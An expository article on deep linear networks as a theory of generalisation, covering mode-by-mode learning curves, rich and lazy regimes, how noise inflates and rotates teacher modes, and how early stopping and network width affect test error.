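# Deep linear networks as a model of generalisation: what carries over to nonlinear networks

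## The puzzles and the simplified model

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights. In most networks, it then applies an activation function to each result. This is a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A deep linear network has no activation functions, so it only multiplies its input by two or more weight matrices in turn. It can compute only linear maps, which makes it unsuited to tasks such as recognising images or writing text. Theorists study it because its training resembles that of nonlinear networks in several respects and because they can often solve the equations that describe its training exactly. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, used it to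 explain two observations about how large networks perform on new data.

### The generalisation puzzle

Training error measures a network's mistakes on the examples it was trained on, and test error measures its mistakes on new examples of the same kind. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, and a network with a large gap has overfitted. Classical statistical theory bounds the gap using capacity, roughly the variety of functions a model can produce as its weights vary. If capacity is small compared with the number of training examples, then with high probability none of these functions does much better on the training data than on new data. A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights, which depends on its width (the number of units in a hidden layer, between input and output) and its depth (the number of weight layers). Large networks often have far more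 weights than training examples, so this theory gives no reason to expect a small gap.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same image network of about 1.65 million weights twice on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, about what guessing would give, after training on random labels. Because the architecture and training procedure were the same in both runs, any bound on the gap between training and test accuracy computed from those alone must be the same for both networks, and to hold for the second it must be at least about 90 percentage points. The usual safeguards against overfitting do not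 explain the good result either. The network scored 85.75% without two of them, random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and adding both raised its accuracy only to 89.05%.

None of this contradicts the classical theorems. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the theorems' conditions do not hold here, so they neither guarantee nor explain generalisation. According to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), standard size-based bounds on the error rates of deep networks often exceed 100%.

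*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that older tools explain generalisation well if one asks how simple the trained network is, rather than how many functions it could express. One bound of this kind adds to the training error a term that grows with the number of bits needed to store the trained model and shrinks with the number of examples. Such bounds are informative even for models with billions of weights, and Wilson's argument is a good reason not to dismiss theory. But the bounds depend on the task, because the number of bits depends on the training data. Lampinen and Ganguli reached a similar conclusion from the linear model, where any tight bound has to take account of task structure. The bounds also give only an upper limit on test error, and do not predict its actual value or when in training it will be lowest.

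The first observation is that once a network is large enough to fit its training data, making it larger has little effect on its lowest test error, while changing the task has a large effect. Sometimes extra size even helps. In 2015 experiments recounted by Sterkenburg and colleagues, Neyshabur and co-workers found that test error kept falling as they enlarged networks beyond the size needed for zero training error. The second observation is that networks can fit both structured and random data but tend to fit structured data sooner. Capacity can't explain the difference, since the same network has the same capacity in both cases.

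### Two weights in a row

Both observations are about the course of training, so a model of them must describe it. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training error fastest, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. Early stopping means ending training when the test error is lowest, before the network starts to fit the noise in its examples. If the learning rate is very small, the weights change almost continuously, and a differential equation called gradient flow approximates their motion. The symbol τ is the inverse of the learning rate, so a larger τ means slower training.

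The smallest deep linear network has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. It multiplies x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. For any fixed weights, this is a straight line through the origin. A single weight w = ab gives the same line, so the second layer does not let the network represent any new functions.

Training is another matter. Suppose the correct rule is to multiply the input by 2, and take the error to be ½(2 − ab)². Gradient flow then gives

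τ da/dt = b(2 − ab),  τ db/dt = a(2 − ab),

whereas a single weight would obey τ dw/dt = 2 − w. In the single-weight equation the speed depends only on the distance still to go. In the pair of equations each weight's speed also depends on the size of the other weight, and this product is what makes the training nonlinear.

If τ = 1 and a = b = 0.1 at the start, the product ab is 0.01 and grows at a rate of (a² + b²)(2 − ab), or about 0.04. A single weight starting at 0.01 grows at a rate of 1.99, about fifty times faster. When a and b have both reached 1, the product grows at a rate of 2, while a single weight of 1 grows at a rate of 1. So the two-layer network improves very slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the answer. Nonlinear networks often show such plateaus followed by sudden improvement.

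The error surface changes too. With one weight, it is a bowl with a single lowest point. With two weights, a = 1 and b = 2 fit the data perfectly, and so do a = −1 and b = −2, but the point halfway between them, a = b = 0, has a higher error because the network outputs zero for every input. A convex (bowl-shaped) surface cannot rise between two of its lowest points, so this one is not convex. The origin is a saddle point, where the surface is flat but slopes down if a and b grow with the same sign and up if they grow with opposite signs. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) proves that the error of a linear network with two or more layers is non-convex unless the zero map is the best answer.

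Training also falls into two regimes depending on the starting weights. If a = b = 0.1 at the start, both weights must grow about fourteenfold, to 1.41. If a = 10 and b = 0, the product starts at zero, but gradient flow ends near a = 10.002 and b = 0.2. The first weight barely changes, so the hidden unit, whose value is ax, is an almost fixed feature that the second weight scales. Theorists call the first regime rich and the second lazy. The hidden features change substantially during training in the rich regime but barely change in the lazy regime, where the network behaves like a model with fixed features.

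The same split appears in nonlinear networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a ReLU network of 200 hidden units learning to imitate one with three. Multiplying the network's output by 0.1 made its weights grow and cluster around the three directions that mattered. Multiplying it by 30 left the weights almost unchanged, although the error still fell. The paper also distinguishes two similarly named simplifications. A deep linear network is linear in its input and nonlinear in its weights, whereas a linearised network, the usual description of the lazy regime, is linear in its weights and can be highly nonlinear in its input. Lampinen and Ganguli's theory concerns deep linear networks that start from small weights.

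### Modes and singular values

With many inputs and outputs, matrices replace a and b, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) reduces the problem to something close to the two-weight case. The SVD writes any matrix as a sum of modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a nonnegative strength called the singular value. Each mode multiplies the amount of input along its input direction by the singular value and sends the result out along its output direction. The input directions of different modes are perpendicular, and so are the output directions.

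The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has two modes. The first responds to what the input's two entries have in common and has strength 3, so the matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which has the same direction and three times the length. The second responds to the difference between the entries and has strength 1, so the matrix turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), which has the same length and the opposite direction. The matrix is the sum of the first mode, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), and the second, with rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5).

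The number of modes with non-zero strength is the rank of the matrix, and the width of a network's layers limits that rank. If one hidden layer of a deep linear network has a single unit, the network can produce only matrices of rank at most one, whatever the other layers look like, because the whole signal passes through that unit. Such a network best approximates the matrix above by reproducing the first mode and dropping the second. The squared strengths of the two modes are 9 and 1, so the network misses one tenth of their sum.

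The oldest important result about these networks concerns that choice of the strongest modes. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, noted that linear units were often dismissed because they compute only linear functions and because several linear layers can always be collapsed into one. They studied them anyway, partly because simulations suggested that poor local minima (valleys in the error surface that are not the deepest) seldom troubled nonlinear networks, and nobody had an analytical result to support this. For one hidden layer, they proved that every minimum of the error gives the same map, the one that keeps the strongest modes, though many pairs of weight matrices have that map as their product. They also proved that every other point where the surface is flat is a saddle. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved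 that linear networks of any depth and width also have no poor local minima.

These results describe where training can end. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied how it gets there. They solved the equations of gradient flow for a class of starting weights and compared the solutions with simulations of linear and nonlinear networks. Their analysis centres on the input-output correlation matrix, the sum over training examples of output times input. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this matrix contains everything in the data that affects learning, and the network learns the matrix's modes. Their work was about training error. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, studied test error for networks with one output. Lampinen and Ganguli then treated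 networks with many outputs, which also let them study how learning one task affects another.

### Teacher and student

Calculating test error exactly requires knowing the right answer, and nobody has a formula for that with photographs. Lampinen and Ganguli therefore used a teacher, a fixed linear network that generates the training data, and a student, the network that learns from them. The teacher has low rank, so its task consists of a few modes, whose strengths they write s̄. Random noise is added to every output the teacher gives for the training inputs. The student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher and may have many more. In their main simulations, the networks had 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the student had 50 hidden units, and the teacher had one or three modes. A is the ratio of outputs to inputs, here one half. They scaled the noise to a fixed size, so s̄ is also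 the signal-to-noise ratio of each teacher mode in the training outputs.

They made one further simplification, which does a lot of work. The training inputs are perpendicular to each other, of length one, and as numerous as the input dimensions. (An appendix relaxes the condition on their number.) The input-output correlation matrix is then exactly the teacher's matrix plus a matrix of noise. Write W̄ for the teacher's matrix, Ŵ for this noisy version and W for the student's matrix, and let ‖·‖² mean the sum of the squared entries. The two errors become

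training error = ‖W − Ŵ‖² / ‖Ŵ‖²,  test error = ‖W − W̄‖² / ‖W̄‖².

A network that always outputs zero scores 1 on both. The test compares the student's outputs with the teacher's noise-free outputs, so a perfect student would score 0. Training pulls the student towards Ŵ, while the test measures its distance from W̄. Generalisation in this model therefore depends on the difference between the two matrices.

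Suppose the teacher is the first mode of the earlier example, the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), which has a single mode of strength 3. Adding noise with rows (0.5, −0.3) and (−0.4, 0.2) gives the matrix in the training data, which has rows (2.0, 1.2) and (1.1, 1.7) and singular values 3.01 and 0.69. The second mode comes from the noise, since the teacher has only one. A student that fits the data perfectly learns both modes and has a test error of 6%. A student that has learned only the stronger mode has a test error of 0.9%, although its training error is higher. Whether early stopping can produce the second student depends on the order in which training picks up the modes and on how clearly the real ones stand out from the noise. Below, ŝ denotes the singular values of the noisy data and s those of the student, which start from a small value ε and change during training.

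These results are exact for linear maps, but Baldi and Hornik had already noted, as Saxe and colleagues also do, that depth adds no expressive power to a linear network, which will perform poorly on complex real problems. The case for studying linear networks anyway rests on a conjecture. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think that much of the behaviour of deep networks comes from the way layers multiply, each scaling the speed at which the others learn, and they want researchers to exhaust that explanation before turning to activation functions. If they are right, results about linear networks should hold at least roughly for nonlinear ones. But a nonlinear network can also build features that no product of matrices contains, and its modes need not stay separate as they do in a linear network.

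## How a deep linear network learns a task one component at a time

The modes of a linear network can stay separate throughout training, and when they do, each one learns like the network with two weights described above. Saxe and colleagues solved the training equations by finding starting weights for which this happens. Let W₁ be the weight matrix from the inputs to the hidden layer and W₂ the matrix from the hidden layer to the outputs, so that W = W₂W₁. With squared error, gradient flow gives

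τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Ŵ − W₂W₁C),  τ dW₂/dt = (Ŵ − W₂W₁C)W₁ᵀ.

Here Ŵ is the input-output correlation matrix, C is the input correlation matrix (the sum over training examples of input times input), and ᵀ denotes the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. When the inputs are white, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance, C is the identity matrix and drops out. The perpendicular, unit-length inputs in Lampinen and Ganguli's set-up meet this condition. The bracket is then Ŵ − W₂W₁, the part of Ŵ that the network has not yet fitted, and each layer changes at a rate equal to this remainder times the transpose of the other layer.

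### Separating the modes

In general these equations tie every weight to every other. Write the SVD of the data as Ŵ = ÛŜV̂ᵀ, where the columns of V̂ are the input directions, the columns of Û are the output directions, and Ŝ is a diagonal matrix of the singular values ŝ. Now choose starting weights

W₁ = R D₁ V̂ᵀ,  W₂ = Û D₂ Rᵀ,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal and R is any rotation of the hidden layer. W₁ measures how much of the input lies along each of the data's input directions and gives each amount its own direction in the hidden layer. W₂ then passes each amount on to the matching output direction. Lampinen and Ganguli call a start of this kind training-aligned, since the network has the data's singular vectors before training begins.

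Putting these weights into the gradient flow equations makes R cancel wherever RᵀR appears:

Ŵ − W₂W₁ = Û(Ŝ − D₂D₁)V̂ᵀ,  τ dW₁/dt = R D₂(Ŝ − D₂D₁) V̂ᵀ.

The rate of change of W₁ has the same form as W₁ itself, which is R times a diagonal matrix times V̂ᵀ. Training therefore changes only the diagonal entries and leaves the directions alone, and the same goes for W₂. If a is one diagonal entry of D₁ and b is the matching entry of D₂, what remains is

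τ da/dt = b(ŝ − ab),  τ db/dt = a(ŝ − ab).

These are the equations of the two-weight network, with ŝ in place of 2. They involve no other mode, so a network with 50 modes trains like 50 separate two-weight networks.

### The learning curve

Multiplying the equation for a by a, and the equation for b by b, gives the same right-hand side, ab(ŝ − ab). So a² and b² always grow at the same rate, and a² − b² keeps its starting value. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the strength of the mode in the student is s = ab = a² = b². Its rate of change is (a² + b²)(ŝ − s), which becomes

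τ ds/dt = 2s(ŝ − s).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed limit. To solve it, put everything that involves s on one side:

dt/τ = ds / (2s(ŝ − s)) = (1/2ŝ) (1/s + 1/(ŝ − s)) ds.

Integrating from the starting strength ε gives the time the mode needs to reach strength s,

t/τ = (1/2ŝ) ln[ s(ŝ − ε) / (ε(ŝ − s)) ],

and solving for s gives the learning curve,

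s(t) = ŝe^(2ŝt/τ) / (e^(2ŝt/τ) − 1 + ŝ/ε).

The mode's strength s starts at ε and approaches ŝ along a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve. While s is small, it grows roughly as εe^(2ŝt/τ). Because ŝ is in the exponent, a modest difference in final strength makes a large difference in how fast modes grow. A mode reaches half its final strength at t/τ = (1/2ŝ) ln(ŝ/ε − 1).

With ε = 0.001, three modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach half their full strength at t/τ of about 1.04, 1.90 and 3.45. Each mode takes 2.2/ŝ, in the same units, to climb from a tenth to nine tenths of its full strength, which is 0.55 for the strongest mode and 2.2 for the weakest. The mode of strength 4 is nine tenths complete at 1.31, just before the mode of strength 2 reaches its first tenth at 1.35. The training error therefore falls in steps. Since the squared strengths are 16, 4 and 1, learning the strongest mode alone reduces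 the error to about 5/21 of its initial value, or 24%, and learning the second reduces it to about 1/21, or 5%.

Smaller starting weights make the steps more distinct, because the waiting time grows with the logarithm of 1/ε while the climbing time does not depend on ε. With ε = 0.000001, the half-height times become 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91.

At a given time t, the network has learned roughly those modes with ŝ greater than (τ/2t) ln(ŝ/ε). In the example, this threshold is about 1.9 at t/τ = 2 and about 0.84 at t/τ = 4. Lampinen and Ganguli describe the falling threshold as a detection wave that sweeps from large singular values to small ones, so it reaches weak noise modes last.

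### The same task with one layer

A single weight matrix trained on the same white inputs obeys τ dW/dt = Ŵ − W. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, set its solution beside the two-layer one:

s(t) = ŝ(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + εe^(−t/τ).

Here ŝ sets the height of the curve but not its speed, so at time t every mode has closed the same fraction of its gap, 1 − e^(−t/τ). The table shows the share of its final strength that each mode has reached, with ε = 0.001.

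| Time t/τ | Two layers, strength 4 | Two layers, strength 2 | Two layers, strength 1 | One layer, any strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 3% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |

If training stops at t/τ = 2, the two-layer network has learned all of the strongest mode and almost none of the weakest. The single-layer network has learned 86% of each, and no stopping time would give it one without the other. Both networks can represent the same functions, so the two-layer network learns the modes in order because of its depth.

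This comparison depends on the inputs being white. If some input directions vary more than others, a single layer also learns in stages, because the weights along a direction with variance v approach their final values at a rate v/τ. That order depends only on the inputs, so a direction that varies a lot is learned early even if it is unrelated to the output. The two-layer network on white inputs instead first learns the component with the strongest relation between input and output.

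In an example from the 2018 paper, learning in stages produces a temporary mistake. The network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than the mode that separates birds from fish, so the network learns it sooner. At first the network separates animals from plants but not birds from fish, and because some animals fly, its prediction that salmon can fly rises. The prediction falls again as the network learns the bird–fish mode. In a single-layer network every prediction moves steadily towards its correct value, so this error never appears.

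### More layers

Let L be the number of weight layers, and suppose that all of them start with the same strength a in a given mode. The mode's overall strength is then s = a^L, and each layer obeys τ da/dt = a^(L−1)(ŝ − s). Combining the two gives the equation that Saxe and colleagues derived in 2013 for any depth:

τ ds/dt = L s^(2−2/L) (ŝ − s).

Setting L = 1 gives the single-layer equation, and L = 2 gives the logistic equation. Adding layers raises the power of s, which makes the early growth slower and the late growth more abrupt. For L = 4, integrating gives a formula for t in terms of s, which Lampinen and Ganguli inverted numerically to obtain the learning curve. With L = 4 and ε = 0.001, the modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach half height at t/τ of about 3.9, 7.8 and 15.5. The mode of strength 4 takes almost four times as long to reach half height as it did with two layers, but it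 climbs from a tenth to nine tenths of its final height in a t/τ of 0.22, less than half the time it took with two layers.

The comparison favours the deeper network because both networks start with the same overall strength. To start at 0.001, each layer needs a strength of 0.18 in the four-layer network but only 0.032 in the two-layer network. If every layer starts at 0.032 instead, the four-layer product is only 0.000001, and the mode of strength 4 reaches half height at about time 125. Saxe notes in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* that deep networks starting from small random weights need exponentially more iterations than a shallow one.

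When the initial weights are small, a deep linear network with three or more layers starts learning more slowly than one with two, partly because of the shape of the error surface near zero. Wendin and Altafini (2025) explain in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that with two layers, the surface curves downwards in some directions from the saddle where all weights are zero, so small weights grow exponentially. With three or more layers, the surface has no curvature at that saddle, and any slope nearby comes only from higher-order terms. If a is the strength of a single layer, its early growth rate is proportional to a with two layers and to a² with three, which is far smaller when a is small.

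Depth need not slow learning this much if the overall starting strength does not shrink as layers are added. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with between 3 and 100 layers of units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They started every mode at an overall strength of 0.001 and used the learning rate that trained fastest at each depth. The learning time levelled off as depth increased.

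With random Gaussian weights, scaled so that signals keep their size on average, learning time kept growing with depth. The product of many such matrices has a few large singular values and many tiny ones, and a mode that starts tiny takes a long time to learn. Random orthogonal matrices only rotate or reflect, so they and their products have singular values of exactly 1. Networks initialised with them learned equally fast at every depth.

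### Balance between the layers

Gradient flow keeps the matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ fixed for any starting weights and inputs, and the constancy of a² − b² is a special case of this law. The two terms change at the same rate because each layer's change is the same remainder multiplied by the other layer. In deeper networks, the law holds for every pair of neighbouring layers.

When the difference is zero, theorists call the layers balanced. Balanced layers have the same singular values, and W₂ reads from the same hidden-layer directions that W₁ writes to. Balance doesn't ensure that the layers are aligned with the data, so a balanced network can start with singular vectors unrelated to those of Ŵ, which it must then learn.

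Small random initial weights are nearly balanced, and the remaining imbalance matters less as the weights grow. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.05 at the start, so that a² − b² = 0.0075. When the network has learned a mode of strength 4, both weights are close to 2. The difference of squares is still 0.0075, so a and b now differ by 0.0075/4, or about 0.002, which is about a tenth of a percent of their size. Wendin and Altafini show that the same happens to whole matrices. The singular values of neighbouring layers rise together, and the corresponding directions line up as they rise, though the directions of two modes can stay mixed if the modes have nearly equal strengths.

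### How random weights find the data's directions

Nobody training a network knows the SVD of its final solution in advance, so the training-aligned start would be of little interest if ordinary random starts behaved differently. For each mode of the data, let **a** be the list of weights from its input direction into the hidden units and **b** the list of weights from the hidden units to its output direction. In a random network these two lists point in unrelated directions. While all the weights are small, the product W₂W₁ is negligible next to Ŵ, and the equations for one mode reduce to

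τ d**a**/dt ≈ ŝ**b**,  τ d**b**/dt ≈ ŝ**a**.

The sum **a** + **b** then grows as e^(ŝt/τ) and the difference **a** − **b** shrinks by the same factor, so the two lists become parallel. By t/τ = 1, the sum has grown about 55-fold for a mode of strength 4, but only 2.7-fold for a mode of strength 1. Strong modes align sooner, and much of their alignment happens before learning them noticeably reduces the error. As the weights grow, the terms left out of this approximation push the lists for different modes apart until they are perpendicular, so each mode ends up with its own hidden direction.

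Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 perpendicular inputs, each paired with 1,000 output features generated by a branching process. A linear network starting from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely but with some delay, because its modes had to compete before they separated.

The delay is longer in deeper networks. Lampinen and Ganguli tracked how well the modes of randomly initialised students aligned with data modes generated from teacher strengths of 6, 4 and 2. The strong modes aligned early with one hidden layer, but with three, alignment was much slower and finished only at about the time the singular value was rising. This is probably because the data reach each layer through small random matrices. In a network of four weight matrices, for example, the early change in W₁ is proportional to (W₄W₃W₂)ᵀŴ, and a middle layer has random matrices on both sides.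 The layers have to grow and align with one another before any of them gets a clear signal from the data, and they lack the exponential amplification that aligns directions in two-layer networks. The formula for deep networks is exact when they start training-aligned, but it predicts learning too early when they start from random weights.

### The assumptions and how far they can be relaxed

The sigmoid formula assumes white inputs, small and balanced initial weights, squared loss, and a learning rate small enough for gradient flow to describe training. It is exact only if the initial weights are also aligned with the data, but even without alignment it is usually a good approximation when the initial weights are small.

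The inputs need not be white. The modes still separate if the input correlation matrix and the input-output correlation matrix share the same input directions, but the speed of each mode also depends on its input variance. Saxe and colleagues found that the two matrices approximately share these directions on MNIST. If the directions differ, the input correlations mix the modes and the simple solution fails.

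*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studies learning rates too large for gradient flow to approximate gradient descent well. With two weight layers, gradient descent can settle on a mode of strength ŝ only if the learning rate is below 1/ŝ. At a learning rate of 0.3, a mode of strength 2 settles and a mode of strength 4 keeps oscillating around its target. The paper proves that for learning rates up to about 1.4 times the limit, and a small enough initialisation, the imbalance between layers shrinks at every step and tends to zero. Large steps therefore break the conservation law in a way that makes the balance assumption more accurate, but the strongest modes no longer follow a smooth curve.

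The assumption of squared loss has proved harder to relax. Squared loss makes the remaining error equal to ŝ − s, which lets the equations close. Some results about the error surface still hold for other losses. Wendin and Altafini report that linear networks without a bottleneck (a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output) have no poor local minima for any smooth convex loss. This result describes where training can end but doesn't give a learning curve.

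The greatest progress concerns the starting weights. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the two-layer equations exactly for starts in which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ equals a number λ times the identity matrix. The starting directions need not match the data's. Very wide networks with a common random initialisation approach this condition, so it is less artificial than it looks. When the start is also aligned with the data, one can see the effect of λ in a single equation. Since b² − a² = λ throughout training, a² + b² equals √(λ² + 4s²), and

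τ ds/dt = √(λ² + 4s²) (ŝ − s).

With λ = 0 this is the logistic equation, and the network learns its modes strongest first. When |λ| is much larger than 2ŝ, the square root is nearly constant and every mode approaches its target as 1 − e^(−|λ|t/τ), as in a single layer but faster. This is the lazy regime, which the earlier example with starting weights of 10 and 0 illustrated.

Between the extremes, the order weakens gradually. With λ = 2 and s starting at zero, the modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach half their final values at t/τ of about 0.24, 0.30 and 0.33. The strongest is still learned first, but the weakest takes only 1.4 times as long, compared with 3.3 times in the balanced example. Learning one component at a time therefore requires both depth and a small, nearly balanced start.

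Dominé and colleagues' solutions still require white inputs, squared loss and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, and they cover only networks with two weight layers. For deeper linear networks, the exact curves above apply only when the initial weights are already aligned with the data's directions.

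## How noise sets the test error and the best time to stop

A deep linear network learns the strongest modes of its training data first. How much this helps on new data depends on which modes come from the teacher, which come from noise, and how accurately the data reproduce the teacher's modes. Lampinen and Ganguli worked this out with random matrix theory, the study of the singular values and vectors of large random matrices, and combined the results with the learning curve s(t) to get the test error at every moment of training.

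### What noise does to a teacher mode

The noise is a matrix with one row per output and one column per input, and its entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/(number of inputs). If the matrix is large, its singular values fill the range from 1 − √A to 1 + √A, called the noise band, and their squares average 1. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, A is 0.5 and the band runs from 0.29 to 1.71.

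Now add a teacher mode of strength s̄. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens to the largest singular values, and to their directions, when a matrix of low rank is added to a large random one. For Gaussian noise and s̄ above A^(1/4), the data contain a mode that stands clear of the noise band, with strength

ŝ = √((1 + s̄²)(A + s̄²)) / s̄,  which is the same as  ŝ² = s̄² + 1 + A + A/s̄².

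The second form shows where the inflation comes from. The noise maps the mode's input direction to a random output vector of squared length about A, and its output direction to a random input vector of squared length about 1. Both squared lengths add to the squared strength. The last term matters only for weak modes. If s̄ = 3 and A = 0.5, then ŝ² ≈ 9 + 1.5 + 0.06, so ŝ ≈ 3.25.

The noise also rotates the mode. The squared cosine of the angle between the teacher's direction and the corresponding direction in the data is

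The expression is 1 − A(1 + s̄²) / (s̄²(A + s̄²)) for the output direction and 1 − (A + s̄²) / (s̄²(1 + s̄²)) for the input direction.

The overlap O is the product of the cosines of the angles by which noise turns the output and input directions. For s̄ = 3, the output direction turns by 14° and the input direction by 19°, so O = 0.970 × 0.946 = 0.918. The input direction turns further because it has 100 coordinates that noise can disturb, while the output direction has 50.

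At s̄ = A^(1/4), the formula for ŝ gives 1 + √A, the top edge of the noise band, and both cosines are zero. If the teacher mode is weaker, the largest singular value of the data stays at that edge, and the corresponding direction contains no information about the teacher. The detection threshold is therefore s̄ = A^(1/4), or 0.84 with 100 inputs and 50 outputs. The table gives the values for some stronger modes. Its last two columns, derived in the next subsection, show the strength a student should give the mode and the student's resulting test error if the teacher has no other mode.

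| Teacher strength s̄ | Strength in data ŝ | Overlap O | Best student strength | Best test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1.99 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.82 | 1.63 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.92 | 2.75 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 6.12 | 0.98 | 5.88 | 0.04 |

A mode just above the threshold is present in the data but does little to reduce the error. For example, a teacher mode of strength 1 produces a data mode of strength 1.73, barely outside the band, and even the best use of it removes only 8% of the error.

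These formulas hold in the limit of large matrices with a fixed ratio of outputs to inputs and a fixed number of teacher modes. In a finite matrix, ŝ fluctuates around the predicted value and the threshold is not sharp. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that the fluctuations shrink as one over the square root of the matrix size. The threshold also depends on the kind of noise. If the noise is a random rotation matrix, all its singular values are 1, and by their theorem a teacher mode of any strength raises the largest singular value above 1.

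### The test error as a sum of costs

Suppose the teacher has r modes and the student has width n, at least r and no more than the number of outputs. With a training-aligned start, only the student's strengths s change. Expanding ‖W − W̄‖² mode by mode gives Lampinen and Ganguli's formula,

test error = [ (n − r)⟨s²⟩ + Σ (s − s̄)² + Σ 2s s̄(1 − O) ] / Σ s̄²,

where the sums run over the r teacher modes and ⟨s²⟩ is the average squared strength that the student has given to the n − r strongest noise modes. The first term is the cost of fitting noise. The second is the cost of giving a teacher mode the wrong strength. The third is the cost of pointing it in the wrong direction, and it grows with s, because a misdirected mode does more damage the stronger it is.

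For each teacher mode, the second and third terms add up to s² − 2s s̄O + s̄². This is smallest at s = s̄O, where it equals s̄²(1 − O²). The best strength is therefore below both the true strength and the inflated strength in the data. For s̄ = 3, the best strength is 2.75 and the strength in the data is 3.25. If there is only one teacher mode and the student has learned almost no noise, the best test error is 1 − O².

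Inserting s = s̄O into the learning curve gives the time to stop,

t/τ = (1/2ŝ) ln[ (ŝ/ε − 1) / (ŝ/(s̄O) − 1) ].

With 100 inputs, 50 outputs, a student of width 50, one teacher mode of strength 3 and ε = 0.001, the predicted best time to stop is 1.51τ, with a test error of 0.158. Including the noise modes, which are not quite negligible by then, adds about 0.009, so the lowest test error is 0.167, at 1.48τ. The training error is still about 0.77 at that time, because the training data is mostly noise that the student has not fitted.

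Test error rises quickly if training continues past the best stopping time. The top edge of the noise band reaches half its height at 2.2τ, but test error starts rising earlier because many modes near the edge grow together.

| Time t/τ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 5.6 |

The last figure is easy to check. A full-rank student trained to the end reproduces the noisy data exactly, so its squared error is the total squared size of the noise, about 50, divided by that of the teacher, 9. A student that always outputs zero would have an error more than five times smaller.

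The threshold for learned modes, roughly ŝ = (τ/2t) ln(ŝ/ε), gives the same sequence. At 1.5τ it is 2.6, so the network has learned the teacher's mode at 3.25 but not the noise modes, which reach only 1.71. By 3τ it has fallen to 1.2, well inside the noise band, so the network has learned some of the noise too. Lampinen and Ganguli give the threshold as t/τ, which must be a slip, because t/τ rises during training and the threshold in their own solution falls.

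### Why width hardly changes the best error

The student's width n affects the formula only through the noise term (n − r)⟨s²⟩. Each noise mode starts at the small strength ε, so this term starts at about nε² and stays small until the detection wave reaches the noise band. If the teacher's modes are strong enough for the student to learn them before then, the test error reaches its minimum while the noise term is still negligible, and the minimum is the same for every student with n ≥ r. After that, the test error depends strongly on width, because a wider student has more modes to fill with noise. This effect grows with width until the student's rank equals the number of outputs. Further hidden units add nothing to the formula, because the student's matrix can have no more modes.

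For the example with s̄ = 3, the formula gives these values:

| Student width | Lowest test error | Test error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 0.166 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 0.167 | 5.6 |

The lowest error varies slightly with width because the student has learned some noise by the time it stops. A smaller initialisation, ε = 0.000001, separates the learning of strong and weak modes more sharply, and the noise then adds less than 0.0001 to the best error at any width.

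The claim fails if any of its conditions is dropped. A student narrower than the teacher's rank has to leave out at least one teacher mode. An initialisation that is too large adds noise from the beginning. At ε = 0.1, the 49 noise modes of the widest student add 0.054 to the test error before training starts. The teacher's modes must also be well clear of the noise band, which is a stronger requirement than being above the detection threshold. With s̄ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the data mode, at 1.73, grows at almost the same speed as the edge of the band, at 1.71, so no stopping time separates them. Width then matters, although neither a wide nor a narrow student learns much: the formula gives a student of width 50 a lowest error of about 0.98, while an aligned student of width 1, which has no noise modes, would reach 0.92.

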